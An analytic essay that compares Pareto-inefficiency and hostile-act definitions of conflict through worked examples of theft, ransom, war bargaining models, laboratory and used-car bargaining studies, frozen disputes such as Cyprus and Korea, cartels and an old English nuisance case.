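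*Individual precautions to prevent theft* (1991) models a potential victim who tries to minimise the expected amount stolen plus the cost of precautions. Suppose A has goods worth 100 both to her and to a thief, who has a 40% chance of getting them. A lock that costs 10 would reduce this chance to 10%. Her expected loss, including the price of the lock, would fall from 40 to 20, so she buys it. Without the lock, she and the thief could expect 60 and 40, which is efficient. With it, they can expect 80 and 10, which is inefficient because both would prefer that A instead pay the thief 15 to keep away. Oddly, then, if the thief spends nothing, this theft counts as a conflict under the inefficiency definition only because A bought a lock.

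The inefficiency definition would count every theft from A as conflict if we ignored the thief's gain, since A could have been better off and nobody else's welfare would count. But we would be ignoring his gain because he is a thief, and the definition gives no way to identify him as one.

### Ransom

Suppose a thief steals a violin worth 100 to its owner and 60 to him. The theft alone is inefficient because the owner values the violin more, but the outcome becomes Pareto efficient if he returns it for a ransom. If the owner pays 80, the thief ends with 80 and she ends with 20 (the violin less the ransom), 80 less than she had before the theft.

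Under the inefficiency definition, the conflict lasts only until the owner pays the ransom. An owner who refuses on principle prolongs it, and so does a law against paying ransoms. Under the hostile-act definition, the interaction is a conflict because of the theft, and the owner's refusal to pay is not a hostile act.

Even a small expense makes the theft Pareto inefficient. If the thief spends 10 on tools, he ends with 70 and she ends with 20, and both would have done better if she had sent him 75 in advance.

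The prospect of ransom also makes it profitable to steal things that are useless to the thief, such as family letters worth 100 to their owner and nothing to anybody else. Once he has the letters, it is efficient for the owner to buy them back, but he would not have taken them unless he expected her to pay. Bargaining can also fail, as it can in an honest sale. If the thief does not know how much she values the letters, he may hold out for 120, and she will not get them back.

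### Gains from a threat

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both could have avoided the losses by settling. In his model, A and B dispute a territory, and x is A's share, from 0 to 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take the whole territory. War would reduce A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B. If each side values every part of the territory equally and does not mind risk, A expects p − c_A from war and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer peace at any x between p − c_A and p + c_B.

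If A would win a war with probability 0.7 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, A expects 0.6 from war and B expects 0.2. Both sides would do better under any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8.

Now suppose that A holds only 0.3 of the territory and sends an ultimatum. The threat is credible because war is worth 0.6 to A. B cedes land until A has 0.7, since keeping 0.3 is better than the 0.2 that B expects from fighting. But both the old and new borders are efficient, because dividing the land peacefully is a constant-sum interaction and only war would have reduced the total.

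The threat changed the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they do not agree. Before the ultimatum, no agreement meant keeping the old border, with 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. Afterwards it meant war, worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. The narrow version of the hostile-act definition counts this as a conflict because it includes threats of force, but the inefficiency definition does not, however much B loses.

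The ultimatum can also work as a bluff. If fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.5, war would be worth only 0.2 to A, less than the land A already has. But if B believes the ultimatum and gives way, the new border is as efficient as the old one.

Threats can also accompany ordinary trade. Fearon notes that when the United States bought the Louisiana territory from France, military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell. Anyone who uses the hostile-act definition has to decide whether such a sale counts as a conflict.

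Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that in a model where both sides know everything relevant and one makes a final offer, a state that faces a credible threat always prefers to buy off its opponent, however much that takes. It concedes exactly what the opponent expects from war and keeps everything that fighting would have destroyed, so under these assumptions coercion always succeeds and never wastes anything. In the example above, B would offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4.

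Powell considers uncertainty a poor explanation for some wars. In 1939, the more certain the British government became about Hitler's aims, the less willing it was to satisfy them. He shows that a state may fight even with full information if it expects the balance of power to shift against it and its opponent cannot credibly promise not to exploit the shift. For states that care about the future nearly as much as the present, this happens when Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the opponent's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A concession can itself cause such a shift, for instance if it gives the opponent strategic land. So a threat is most likely to waste nothing if giving in does not make the next threat stronger.

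Hammond and colleagues warn that better AI tools for hacking could make extortion cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. But extortion that wastes nothing does not count as conflict under their definition.

### War over an indivisible site

The two countries that both want an indivisible holy site are a harder case, because they do fight. Each valued the site at 100, had an even chance of winning it, and would lose 20 by fighting whether or not it won, so war had an expected value of 30 for each. Verdicts on the war varied as follows.

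| Alternatives to war | Judged before the war | Judged after the war |
|---|---|---|
| One side gives up the site | Not inefficient | Inefficient |
| One side gives up the site, or both accept a coin toss | Inefficient | Inefficient |

In a footnote, Clifton claims that when rational agents fight because an issue is indivisible, the conflict "is not inefficient for them". This is true in only one of the table's four cells, where a country can only fight or give up the site and we judge efficiency before anyone knows who will win.

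But Clifton defines costly conflict as inefficiency ex post, and both countries would have done better if the eventual loser had given up the site at the start. The footnote is therefore wrong by the post's own definition. It also contradicts the appendix, which lists indivisibility combined with an inability to randomise among the causes of inefficient outcomes.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle to a peaceful settlement. A war over an indivisible prize is itself a lottery. If A wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, A expects p(1 − d) and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If they draw lots with the same odds, they expect p and 1 − p, which is more for both. Even a state that likes gambling prefers the draw, since the odds are the same and the winner gets the whole prize.

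The two countries still need a way to make the loser accept the result. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which arbitration saves both parties money only if the loser cannot then go to court. So he classes such wars as failures of commitment. If nothing can bind the two countries, they cannot use the coin toss, and the footnote is right after all about what they could have achieved ex ante.

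Fearon doubts that many issues are truly indivisible, since states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns. He mentions a report that Mafia families used lotteries to share out construction contracts and so avoided wars. A family that loses one draw can hope to win the next, which gives it a reason to keep its word. Taking turns is not always practical. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the dispute was over which prince should be king of Spain, and alternating between princes would have broken too many conventions.

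Mistaken confidence can have the same effect as indivisibility. Fearon imagines two states that could divide $100 or fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. Each is sure it would win, so each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. By their own beliefs, they have no better alternative than war. But one of them is wrong, and it will end up with none of the $100 and still have paid $20 to fight.

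Fearon concludes that war is always inefficient ex post as long as both sides bear some cost, unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake. Applied ex post, the inefficiency definition therefore includes practically every real war, but it still leaves out the ultimatum that B obeyed.

### Spite

Clifton describes pure spite as behaving as though one wanted to minimise another agent's payoff. If B is purely spiteful towards A, his payoff is the negative of hers. Their payoffs sum to zero, so the interaction is constant-sum and every outcome is Pareto efficient. If B burns down A's barn, for example, any outcome better for A would be worse for B.

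With milder spite, whether the act is efficient depends on whether A can pay B not to do it. Suppose A's barn is worth 50 to her, the fuel to burn it costs B 10, and each unit A loses gives him as much pleasure as half a unit of money. Burning the barn gives him 25 in pleasure, a net gain of 15 after fuel. If he can only burn the barn or leave it, the fire is efficient. But if A could pay him 20 to leave it, the fire is inefficient, because she would lose 20 instead of 50, and he would gain 30 (20 in money and 10 in pleasure from her loss) instead of 15.

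If B is spiteful but also wants money, B would rather take A's 50 than see it burn, since A suffers equally either way. A fire is therefore efficient only if B doesn't care about money or no payment is possible.

Clifton thinks pure spite is quite unlikely. But when a training process selects the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain an advantage by harming an opponent, even if it also does itself some harm. If only the difference between two agents' scores matters, each agent's gain is the other's loss.

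We can ignore B's malicious pleasure, just as we can ignore Prude's wish to stop Lewd from enjoying the book, and the fire is then wasteful.

### Attacks that fail

Suppose the pump is worth 100 to A and only 60 to B, so it already belongs to the person who values it more. One night B tries the door of A's shed, finds it locked and walks home. A never finds out and still has her pump. Apart from B's walk, the outcome is the same as if he had stayed home.

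If B found the walk a nuisance, the outcome is inefficient on the standard definition, because B could have been better off without making A worse off. It is not a conflict on Clifton's definition, which requires everyone to prefer the alternative, because A is indifferent. If B enjoyed the walk, the outcome is not a conflict on either definition. The verdict depends on how B felt about the walk, not on what he meant to do to A.

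The verdict can be different ex ante. If B had a one in four chance of finding the door unlocked and would have kept the pump, A could expect 75 and B 15. Both would have preferred A to pay B 20 to stay at home. So the attempt was inefficient before B tried the door but possibly efficient afterwards, whereas the war over the holy site, without a coin toss, was inefficient only afterwards.

Failed attacks are also a problem for the narrow version of the hostile-act definition, which lists seizure but not attempted seizure. Someone who applies it must decide whether trying a locked door, sending a forged letter that nobody believes, or firing a shot that misses is a hostile act. The broad version includes all three because it depends on what the attacker intended. It would include the attempt on A's shed even if A later found B's footprints, bought a better lock, and so stopped a more capable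 thief from taking everything she owned.

### Fear, guarding and precedent

One might object that these examples, like the stolen pump, seem efficient only because they leave out the victims' fear, the new locks their neighbours buy and the encouragement to other criminals. On this view, the two definitions agree once we include these effects.

This reply is right about theft as a practice. Econlib, an online economics library, points out that if stealing pays better than washing dishes or waiting on tables, people will leave those jobs to steal. The returns from theft then fall, because thieves have already taken what was easy to steal and victims install alarms and buy guard dogs. If this continues until a thief earns no more than a dishwasher, thieves would be no worse off without theft, and everyone else would be better off. An unusually gifted thief would lose, but everyone else could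 easily compensate him.

The reply is less convincing about single acts. A lock that A bought last year is not a cost of tonight's burglary. Suppose a bookkeeper takes a few cents from each of a million accounts with a few keystrokes, and no customer notices. Nobody is afraid, buys a lock or copies him. The customers lose exactly what he gains, and the outcome is efficient because he hid the theft. If someone tells the customers, they worry and change banks, and the outcome becomes inefficient. It would be strange if the theft became a conflict only because someone exposed it.

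Counting precedent can also shift the blame for the inefficiency to the victim. When the violin's owner pays 80 to get it back, other thieves learn that owners pay. If we include the cost of later thefts, her payment may make the outcome inefficient and refusing to pay may be efficient, even though the theft is equally wrong either way.

The cost of guarding can make an attack look like an improvement. Powell observes that states may prefer to fight if deterring an attack for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. For example, suppose two neighbours each own land worth 50 and must each spend 5 a year on guards. After ten years, each has spent as much on guards as its land is worth. If they instead fight for all the land at the start, with even odds and a cost of 20 each, each can expect 30. War is then better for both than guarded peace, though both would be better off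 still if they trusted each other enough to dismiss the guards.

The more serious difficulty is that the alternative that is better for both sides can be for the victim to give in. Suppose B steals 100 in cash from A, who then spends 15 on a new lock. B gains 100 and A loses 115. The theft is inefficient, but leaving A alone would not have been better for both of them, because B would have had nothing. They would both have been better off if A had handed B 105. The same is true of the war in Fearon's model. When A holds 0.3 of the land and can expect 0.6 from fighting, keeping the old border is not better for both sides than war. B has to give up at least 0.3 of the territory before A would prefer peace.

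## Measured bargaining failures and frozen disputes

In the examples so far, we stipulated what the pump was worth to A and B. When a real sale falls through, observers usually don't know what the item was worth to each side, so they can't tell whether both could have gained from a deal. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the values themselves.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, had 110 people at two Californian universities bargain in pairs. In each round, a pair divided a sum of $1 to $6, with each whole number of dollars equally likely. One player knew the sum and the other knew only the odds. They had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's share, which they proposed by clicking on a scale. If their proposals matched for a second and a half, the uninformed player got that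 share and the informed player got the rest. Otherwise both got nothing. People kept the same role for 120 rounds but changed partners at random, and the experimenters paid them for a random 15% of the rounds.

In every round, a deal could have made both players better off, but on average they reached one in only 61% of rounds. They lost $1.13 per round, about a third of the average pie of $3.50. The players could communicate only by clicking, so they could not threaten each other or lie about the pie in words. In hindsight, about two in five rounds were therefore conflicts under the inefficiency definition, while none were under the narrow version of the hostile-act definition.

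Some of these failures discourage informed players from making low offers when the pie is large. If uninformed players accepted every low offer, informed players would make low offers whatever the size of the pie. Refusing some of them makes this less attractive, because an informed player with a large pie has more to lose from a refusal. Camerer and colleagues show that, given these incentives, failures at a particular pie size can be efficient if the ratio of that pie to the next larger one is less than the probability that the pie is at least the larger size, given that it is at least the smaller. For a $1 pie, the ratio is 1/2 and the probability is 5/6, so failures can be efficient. For a $4 pie, the ratio is 4/5 and the probability is 2/3, so they cannot.

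The researchers worked out two equilibria. In the "efficient" equilibrium, players split pies of up to $4 equally, and the uninformed player gets $2 of any larger pie. In the "equal split" equilibrium, they split every pie equally when they agree, but they more often fail to agree.

| Pie | Deals observed | Deals in the efficient equilibrium | Deals in the equal split equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
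| $1 | 42% | 40% | 29% |
| $2 | 48% | 60% | 43% |
| $3 | 54% | 80% | 57% |
| $4 | 69% | 100% | 71% |
| $5 | 73% | 100% | 86% |
| $6 | 81% | 100% | 100% |

At these rates, a pair would lose an average of 33 cents per round in the first equilibrium and 83 cents in the second, and the real players lost more than either amount.

The players could have done better with a simple rule. Suppose the uninformed player always gets $1.60 if the pie is at least $2, and they make no deal over a $1 pie. The uninformed player then averages $1.33 per round and the informed player $2.00. The reported deal rates and payoffs imply that the real players averaged only about $0.98 and $1.39. Neither player can gain by abandoning the rule while the other sticks to it, and the uninformed player never needs to know the size of the pie. The players' actual behaviour was therefore inefficient when judged before anyone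 sees the pie, even if we count only alternatives they could have achieved themselves.

But the rule gives the informed player 40 cents of a $2 pie and $4.40 of a $6 pie. The experimenters controlled how many dollars players got but not how players felt about the amounts, and some may dislike such unequal divisions so much that they would rather have nothing.

Disagreement about fairness can prevent a deal even when private information is not the problem. Camerer and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and others in which two people divided points that were worth more money to one of them than to the other. In theory they should always have agreed, but 10–20% of the negotiations failed. Many failed because one player wanted to split the points equally and the other wanted to split the money equally, each preferring the principle that paid them more.

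*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that people who could communicate before bargaining achieved more than any equilibrium predicts, especially if they talked face to face. Pairs did this by coordinating on a single price that reflected the object's worth to both of them. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) also reports that communication helps bargainers do better than economic theory predicts.

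If players cared only about money, they could beat the theoretical limit only if some of them passed up a profitable lie. So the theorem on private values describes what self-interested traders can achieve, and real people who talk to each other may do better. But talking also lets dishonest players commit fraud, which they could hardly do if they could only click on a scale. Letting people talk can therefore reduce conflict under the inefficiency definition while making it more likely under the hostile-act definition.

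### Used cars

Professional traders bargain for larger stakes, but nobody assigns them a value for what they trade. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) studied about 265,000 bargaining sequences from auctions where American car dealers buy used cars from other dealers, banks and rental companies. The seller sets a secret minimum price. If the bidding stops below it, the seller and the highest bidder take turns making offers, starting from the auction price.

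Larsen used the bids to estimate what the cars were worth to buyers, and the sellers' first responses to set limits on what the cars were worth to sellers. For example, a seller who accepts $8,000 presumably values the car at no more than that, and one who walks away presumably values it at $8,000 or more.

About 35% of the negotiations failed. In some of these, nothing was lost, because the seller valued the car more than the buyer did. But Larsen estimates that 17–24% of all negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the car more, and that traders lost 12–23% of the gains they could have made.

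Private information explains very little of this loss. The best bargaining procedure that respects the traders' incentives would fall short of perfect efficiency by only about $9–59 per negotiation. Real bargaining fell short of that procedure by another $377–1,123 for cars sold by dealers and $223–834 for cars sold by large institutions such as banks and rental companies. Larsen suggests that the traders may have settled into a bad equilibrium, that taking turns to make offers may be an inefficient way to bargain, or that the best procedure may be impractical because it is too complicated and requires everyone to know how values are distributed. If the best procedure is impractical, it was not really available to the traders, so by the stricter standard their failure to use it was not a conflict.

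At least some of the failures may have been avoidable even without an ideal procedure. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, examined tens of thousands of negotiations over used cars in which a mediator employed by another company spoke to both sides by telephone. The best mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. They helped people agree sooner rather than making them persist when they disagreed.

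Under the inefficiency definition, tens of thousands of the negotiations in Larsen's data were conflicts, but it would be hard to identify which ones. Estimates of how values vary across all buyers and sellers don't reveal what one car was worth to one dealer, so someone who wanted to punish dealers for such conflicts would not know which dealers were responsible.

### After the judgment

Economists influenced by Ronald Coase expect people to reach an efficient result by bargaining, whatever a court decides, as long as bargaining is easy. Suppose a court orders a workshop to stop making noise at night. If working at night is worth 30,000 to the workshop's owner and quiet is worth 10,000 to his neighbour, she could sell him permission for 20,000, and both would gain.

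The legal scholar Ward Farnsworth tested this expectation in a 1999 article, *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?* According to Shmueli (2015), in *Post-Judgment Bargaining with a Conversation with the Honorable Professor Guido Calabresi*, Farnsworth used legal databases to find twenty appealed disputes between neighbours in which bargaining looked easy and the court had clearly given the right to one side. The lawyers told him that nobody had made a deal and that in most cases nobody had tried. They said that their clients hated each other or did not think of their rights as something to sell. Some clients considered an offer of money a bribe.

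In a later essay, *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, Farnsworth acknowledges several weaknesses in his study. The sample was small. The courts may have given every right to the side that valued it more, which would have left nothing to bargain over. The lawyers did not think the parties would have bargained if the cases had gone the other way, but they were guessing. People who fight a neighbour all the way to judgment are probably angrier than those who settle early.

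*Emotional bargaining after litigation* (2024) reports a laboratory test of whether animosity before a negotiation prevents deals. Animosity reduced the deal rate by three percentage points in one treatment. The researchers suggest that the effect may be small because people are mostly rational or because a laboratory cannot make them hate each other very much.

Even if hatred explains all twenty cases, the neighbours may not have wasted anything. Suppose the workshop's neighbour would find taking the owner's money so humiliating that she would refuse anything less than 50,000. No price then suits them both, and if we count her feelings, the failure to trade is efficient. Intense hatred can therefore prevent a missed bargain from being a conflict under the inefficiency definition. But if we ignore her feelings, as we ignored Prude's wish to stop Lewd from reading, the missed bargain wastes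 20,000.

People can also miss bargains without any enmity. Farnsworth describes a study by John Donohue of an Illinois programme that paid $500 when an unemployed person found a job and kept it for four months. The programme randomly assigned people to a group in which the worker got the money or one in which the employer did. The worker and employer could have agreed to share it in either case, but people were far more likely to claim it when it went to the worker. Perhaps job applicants thought mentioning the employer's bonus would make a bad impression. When nobody claimed the $500, the worker and employer missed a gain but the state kept the money, so whether it was wasted depends on whether taxpayers count as affected parties.

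Shmueli presents a case in which bitter enemies do bargain after a judgment. Under Jewish law, a marriage ends only if the husband freely gives his wife a bill of divorce, called a *get*. In Shmueli's illustration, Ben will not give Anne a *get* unless she hands over her half of a home worth $270,000 and another $50,000 in cash. She cannot afford this, and without a *get* she cannot remarry in a religious ceremony. So she sues him in a civil court, hoping to win damages she can give up in return for the divorce. Shmueli cites research by Amihai Radzyner showing that couples make such exchanges in practice.

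Unlike the quarrelling neighbours, Anne wanted the damages only as something to trade for a divorce. Her case is difficult to classify under the hostile-act definition. Ben has used neither force nor fraud, and religious family law permits his refusal unless a rabbinical court orders him to divorce her. But some civil courts treat such a refusal as a wrong that entitles the wife to damages. The damages end the deadlock through a lawful threat, since the state can take Ben's money if he does not pay.

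### How a standoff lasts

Before Anne sues, Ben may refuse the divorce because he expects her to give in first. If Anne expects the same of him, they can stay deadlocked for years, even though both lose by it.

Suppose that a settlement would be worth 10 a year for ever, and that neither side gets anything until they settle. Each wants 6 a year and offers the other 4. Each has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a payment next year is worth 95% as much to them as the same payment now. A side that accepts 4 immediately gets

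4 + 4(0.95) + 4(0.95)² + … = 4/0.05 = 80

If one side holds out and the other gives way after t years, the first side gets 6 a year from then on, which is worth 120 × 0.95ᵗ today. Accepting 4 a year now is worth 80. Holding out is therefore better if the other side gives way within seven years, since the payoff is worth about 83.8 after a seven-year wait but only 79.6 after eight.

The pair loses 10 each year it waits. If one side gives way after seven years, the winner's payoff is worth about 84 today and the loser's about 56. If they had agreed on 5 each at the start, each side's payoff would have been worth 100. The outcome is inefficient even though the winner was right to hold out, given when the other side gave way.

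A side may keep waiting even if the other is unlikely to give way soon. Suppose one side holds out for one more year and then gives in if the other has not. It gets 0.95 × 120 = 114 if the other side gives way in that time and 0.95 × 80 = 76 if not. On average, this is better than giving in now for 80 if the other side's chance of giving way that year is more than 4/38, or about 10.5%. If each side has about this chance of giving way each year, roughly one standoff in nine lasts more than ten years, but practically none lasts fifty.

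Standoffs can last much longer if each side receives something while they disagree. Suppose each gets 3 a year during the standoff. Holding out for 6 is better than accepting 4 now if the other side gives way within 21 years. The pair loses only 4 a year, however, instead of 10. A side that gets 4 a year from the standoff has no reason to accept 4.

Waiting may also be the only way for one side to prove that an offer is too low. Camerer and colleagues note that in nearly every labour strike, the two sides could have agreed earlier to the terms they eventually accepted. The usual explanation in game theory is that workers who are willing to go without pay show that the employer's offer really is too low for them, whereas workers who only said so might be bluffing.

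Holding out involves no force or fraud, so it is not hostile under the narrow version of the hostile-act definition. The broad version is harder to apply. When A asked too much for the pump, B's loss was only a side effect of A's wish for more money. But someone who prolongs a deadlock may be using the other side's losses as a means to make them give way. On that reading, many strikes and standoffs are conflicts under the broad version as well as under the Pareto definition.

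### Cyprus and Korea

Cyprus and Korea have been divided for far longer than the simple waiting model predicts. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, after a coup that Greece's military rulers had supported, and took control of the north of the island. United Nations peacekeepers patrol a buffer zone between the two parts, and only Turkey recognises the state that Turkish Cypriots later declared in the north. In Korea, an armistice ended the fighting in 1953, but the two sides never signed a peace treaty, and their armies face each other across a demilitarised zone.

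To show that either division is Pareto inefficient, one has to find a settlement that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Both divisions seem wasteful, since soldiers who guard a line could be doing something else and people on either side could trade and travel, but that waste doesn't identify such a settlement. In 2004, Turkish Cypriots voted for a United Nations plan to reunite the island and Greek Cypriots voted against it. The vote is evidence that Greek Cypriots preferred the division to that plan, but not that they would prefer the division to every plan.

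An estimate of how much a settlement would raise a country's income doesn't establish that the standoff is Pareto inefficient. It may show that the gains are large enough to compensate everyone, but some people care about things that money cannot easily replace, such as a family home, security or national independence. The result also depends on whose losses count. If Korea reunited under one government, the other government's leaders would lose power and perhaps their lives. If their losses count, a settlement that would make millions of people richer may still not be a Pareto improvement on the standoff.

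### Counting conflicts by deaths

Researchers who count conflicts usually avoid such questions by looking for fighting. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) keep one of the main lists. Their codebook (UCDP/PRIO 2011) defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year.

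The number of conflicts counted depends heavily on how many deaths the definition requires. *Armed Conflict 1946–2001* (Gleditsch, Wallensteen and colleagues, 2002) uses a threshold of 25 battle deaths, compared with the 1,000 it reports for the older Correlates of War project. It counts 225 armed conflicts between 1946 and 2001, of which 34 were active in 2001.

This way of counting is closer to the hostile-act definition than to the inefficiency definition, because it requires armed force and ignores whether the parties had a better alternative. But it leaves out hostile acts that kill few people or none, such as an ultimatum that makes a state give up territory or a blockade that nobody tries to break. In November 2010, North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people, far too few to reach the threshold by themselves. The count would also leave out a year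 in which two armies faced each other at enormous expense without firing a shot.

A dataset of frozen conflicts fills part of this gap. *Frozen conflicts in world politics* (Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues, 2021) identifies 42 cases between 1946 and 2011 in which the parties had left a core issue unresolved. The dataset covers the whole world, although people often use "frozen conflict" only for disputes in the former Soviet Union. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, the researchers started with wars from the Uppsala and Correlates of War data and removed those with fewer than 500 battle deaths. Two people then independently identified the unresolved issue in each dispute and recorded whether the dispute had ended peacefully, ended violently, withered away or remained ongoing in 2011.

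The Frozen Conflict Dataset is useful for finding standoffs that annual death counts miss, but not for finding standoffs without hostile acts. Its website defines a frozen conflict as a "protracted, post-war conflict process", so every case begins with a war. A territorial dispute that cost both sides a fortune for fifty years without bloodshed would not qualify. We therefore cannot use the dataset to find out how often states waste value peacefully.

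### Standoffs with and without force

Whether Cyprus and Korea count as conflicts under the hostile-act definition depends partly on the period considered. Each dispute as a whole clearly counts, because both involved invasions. In a quiet year there may be no attacks, but the armies are there to show that they would fight. If these standing threats count as hostile acts, the quiet years are conflicts too. If the standoffs are also wasteful, as seems likely, the two definitions agree about them.

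The non-aggression principle allows force against aggressors, so it can justify a soldier who guards a border and threatens only people who try to cross it, provided the border is in the right place. In Cyprus, the soldiers in the north stand on land from which many Greek Cypriots fled in 1974. The refugees regard the occupation as a seizure that never ended, while Turkey says that its troops protect Turkish Cypriots. Deciding which soldiers are threatening and which are guarding would require settling much of the dispute first.

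Suppose an inventor and a manufacturer could together earn 10 a year from a patented valve. Each holds out for 6, and nobody makes the valve until they agree. They lose as much as the two sides in the waiting model, but neither has attacked or threatened the other. This deadlock is a conflict under the inefficiency definition. Under the hostile-acts definition, it is one only if we accept the broad version and think the two are deliberately wearing each other down.

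Even here, a threat of force lies behind the deadlock. If the manufacturer made the valve without a licence, a court could order him to stop, and officials could seize his goods if he refused. But if that made the deadlock hostile, every honest sale would be hostile too, since the police would also stop B from taking A's pump. The hostile-act definition therefore needs an exception for the enforcement of rights. The exception is easy to apply to the valve, because both sides accept that the inventor owns the patent and disagree only about the price.

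The inventor and the manufacturer are also freer to leave, since either may find another partner, whereas the two Korean states will always be neighbours. This makes it harder for an outsider to say that the inventor and the manufacturer are wasting anything. The inventor may be refusing 4 because she expects another firm to offer her 7, and if she is right, signing now would be a mistake. The manufacturer may know of a cheaper valve. An outsider who sees only an unsigned licence cannot tell whether the two are in a costly deadlock or simply have no reason to make a deal.

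## Markets and sport as permitted rivalry

The inventor who turned down 4 a year hoped another firm would offer 7. If one does, the first manufacturer loses the valve and may have to close, but nobody has wronged him. Rivals in markets and sport harm each other like this all the time, often on purpose, and the law mostly allows it.

### Harm that works through prices

Suppose A repairs pumps for ten farmers a year. Each job costs her 30 and she charges 60, so she earns 300. B then opens a workshop nearby. His jobs also cost 30, but he charges 50 and takes all ten customers. Of the 300 that A loses, B gets 200 and the farmers save 100. The pumps work as well as before, and the total has not changed. If each job costs B only 20 and he still charges 50, he earns 300, the farmers still save 100, and the total rises by 100.

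Economists call A's loss a pecuniary externality, an effect on somebody else that works only through prices. Such a loss usually comes with an equal gain to somebody. Smoke from B's forge that spoiled A's washing would be different, because nobody would gain what A lost.

The first welfare theorem extends this point to a whole economy. If people can buy and sell as much as they like at prices that none of them can influence, the outcome is Pareto-efficient. To see why, suppose some other allocation would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person cannot afford his share of it, or he would have bought it. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as they spend now, or they could have bought it and had money left over for something more. So at current prices the whole allocation costs more than everyone's combined income. But those incomes include the value of everything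 people own and the largest profits that firms can make at those prices, so the economy cannot produce that allocation.

The proof assumes that no buyer or seller is large enough to move a price, that everything people care about has a market (which rules out the smoke), that each person always wants a little more of something, and that buyers know what they are buying. The theorem also assumes that people keep their contracts and leave one another's property alone. Its conclusion that rivalry wastes nothing therefore applies only to people who already refrain from theft and fraud.

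A's repair business did not meet the first condition, since she charged 60 for work that cost her 30. This matters if B has to pay 100 a year in rent. He then earns only 100, the farmers save 100, and A still loses 300, so the total falls by 100. Everyone would do at least as well if A cut her price to 50 and paid B 110 a year to stay away, which would leave her with 90 instead of nothing. So taking customers can waste value, but the waste is the rent on an unneeded workshop, not A's lost income. Competition authorities would probably prosecute the deal that prevents this waste, because A would be paying a rival to stay out of her market.

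Price changes can also waste value when people cannot borrow freely or insure themselves. When a bank sells many houses in a hurry, other houses lose value too, and their owners may no longer be able to borrow against them to start profitable businesses.

### A cartel and a price war

Suppose buyers will take Q units of a good at a price of P = 10 − Q, and each unit costs 2 to make. Two sellers who agree on a price together earn (P − 2)(10 − P), which is largest when P = 6. They sell 4 units and earn 16, or 8 each. Of those who buy, the buyer who values a unit most values it at 10 and gains 4, the one who values it least gains almost nothing, and together the buyers gain (4 × 4)/2 = 8.

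Each seller is then tempted to undercut the other. If one charges 5 while the other stays at 6, the cheaper seller sells 5 units and earns 15 instead of 8. The other can respond by cutting its price to 4, selling 6 units and earning 12 instead of nothing. Small cuts remain profitable until the price reaches 2.

| | Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
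| Cartel | 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Price war | 2 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

If only the sellers count as affected parties, the inefficiency definition classifies the price war as a conflict, because both sellers would rather have 8 each than nothing, and it does not classify the cartel as one. If buyers count too, the classifications reverse. The price war is then efficient because it produces a total gain of 32, the most any arrangement can produce. The cartel produces 8 less because the sellers don't make four units that buyers value at more than they cost. If the buyers paid the sellers 20 to charge 2, the buyers would keep 12 instead of 8 and the sellers would have 20 instead of 16.

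That bargain would require all the buyers to act together. If the only alternatives are other single prices, the cartel is efficient, since the sellers earn most at 6 and any other price would hurt them. But the sellers might be able to charge buyers different prices. If they sold two more units at 4 to buyers who would not pay 6, they would earn another 4 and the new buyers would gain 2. This works only if the sellers can tell the buyers apart and stop them from reselling. A cartel is a conflict under the inefficiency definition only if buyers count and some such arrangement is available.

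Hammond and colleagues class price-fixing as collusion, even when pricing software learns it without instructions, because in markets "efficiency results from competition, not cooperation". But we cannot tell from the sellers' payoffs alone whether they ought to cooperate, since they face the same temptation as the two farmers with the pesticide. We want the farmers to cooperate but not the sellers, because price-fixing makes the sellers' customers pay more.

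### Frightened ducks

Neither the cartel nor the price war involves a narrow hostile act. Judges have long had to decide which ways of ruining a rival are acceptable, and an English court faced the question in 1707 in *Keeble v Hickeringhall*. Samuel Keeble used a decoy pond with nets to catch wild ducks for sale. His neighbour, Edmund Hickeringill (spelled differently in the case name), fired guns from his own land to scare the ducks away. Hickeringill's side objected that he had not trespassed, that wild ducks did not belong to Keeble, and that Keeble could not say how many he had lost.

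Chief Justice Holt decided for Keeble. He said that a man may open a school near another man's and draw away his pupils, which harms the first schoolmaster but does him no legal wrong. The newcomer may not shoot at the pupils to frighten them away. By the same reasoning, Hickeringill, who already had a decoy of his own, could lawfully have ruined Keeble by building a better one.

Holt's distinction does not depend on waste. The gunfire was probably wasteful as well as hostile, since ducks that fly away are no use to either man. But if the noise had driven every duck into Hickeringill's nets, the catch would have passed from one man to the other, as it would with a better decoy. The lawful method can even be more wasteful, if both men spend heavily on bigger ponds to catch the same ducks, as the thief and the owner did on ladders and locks.

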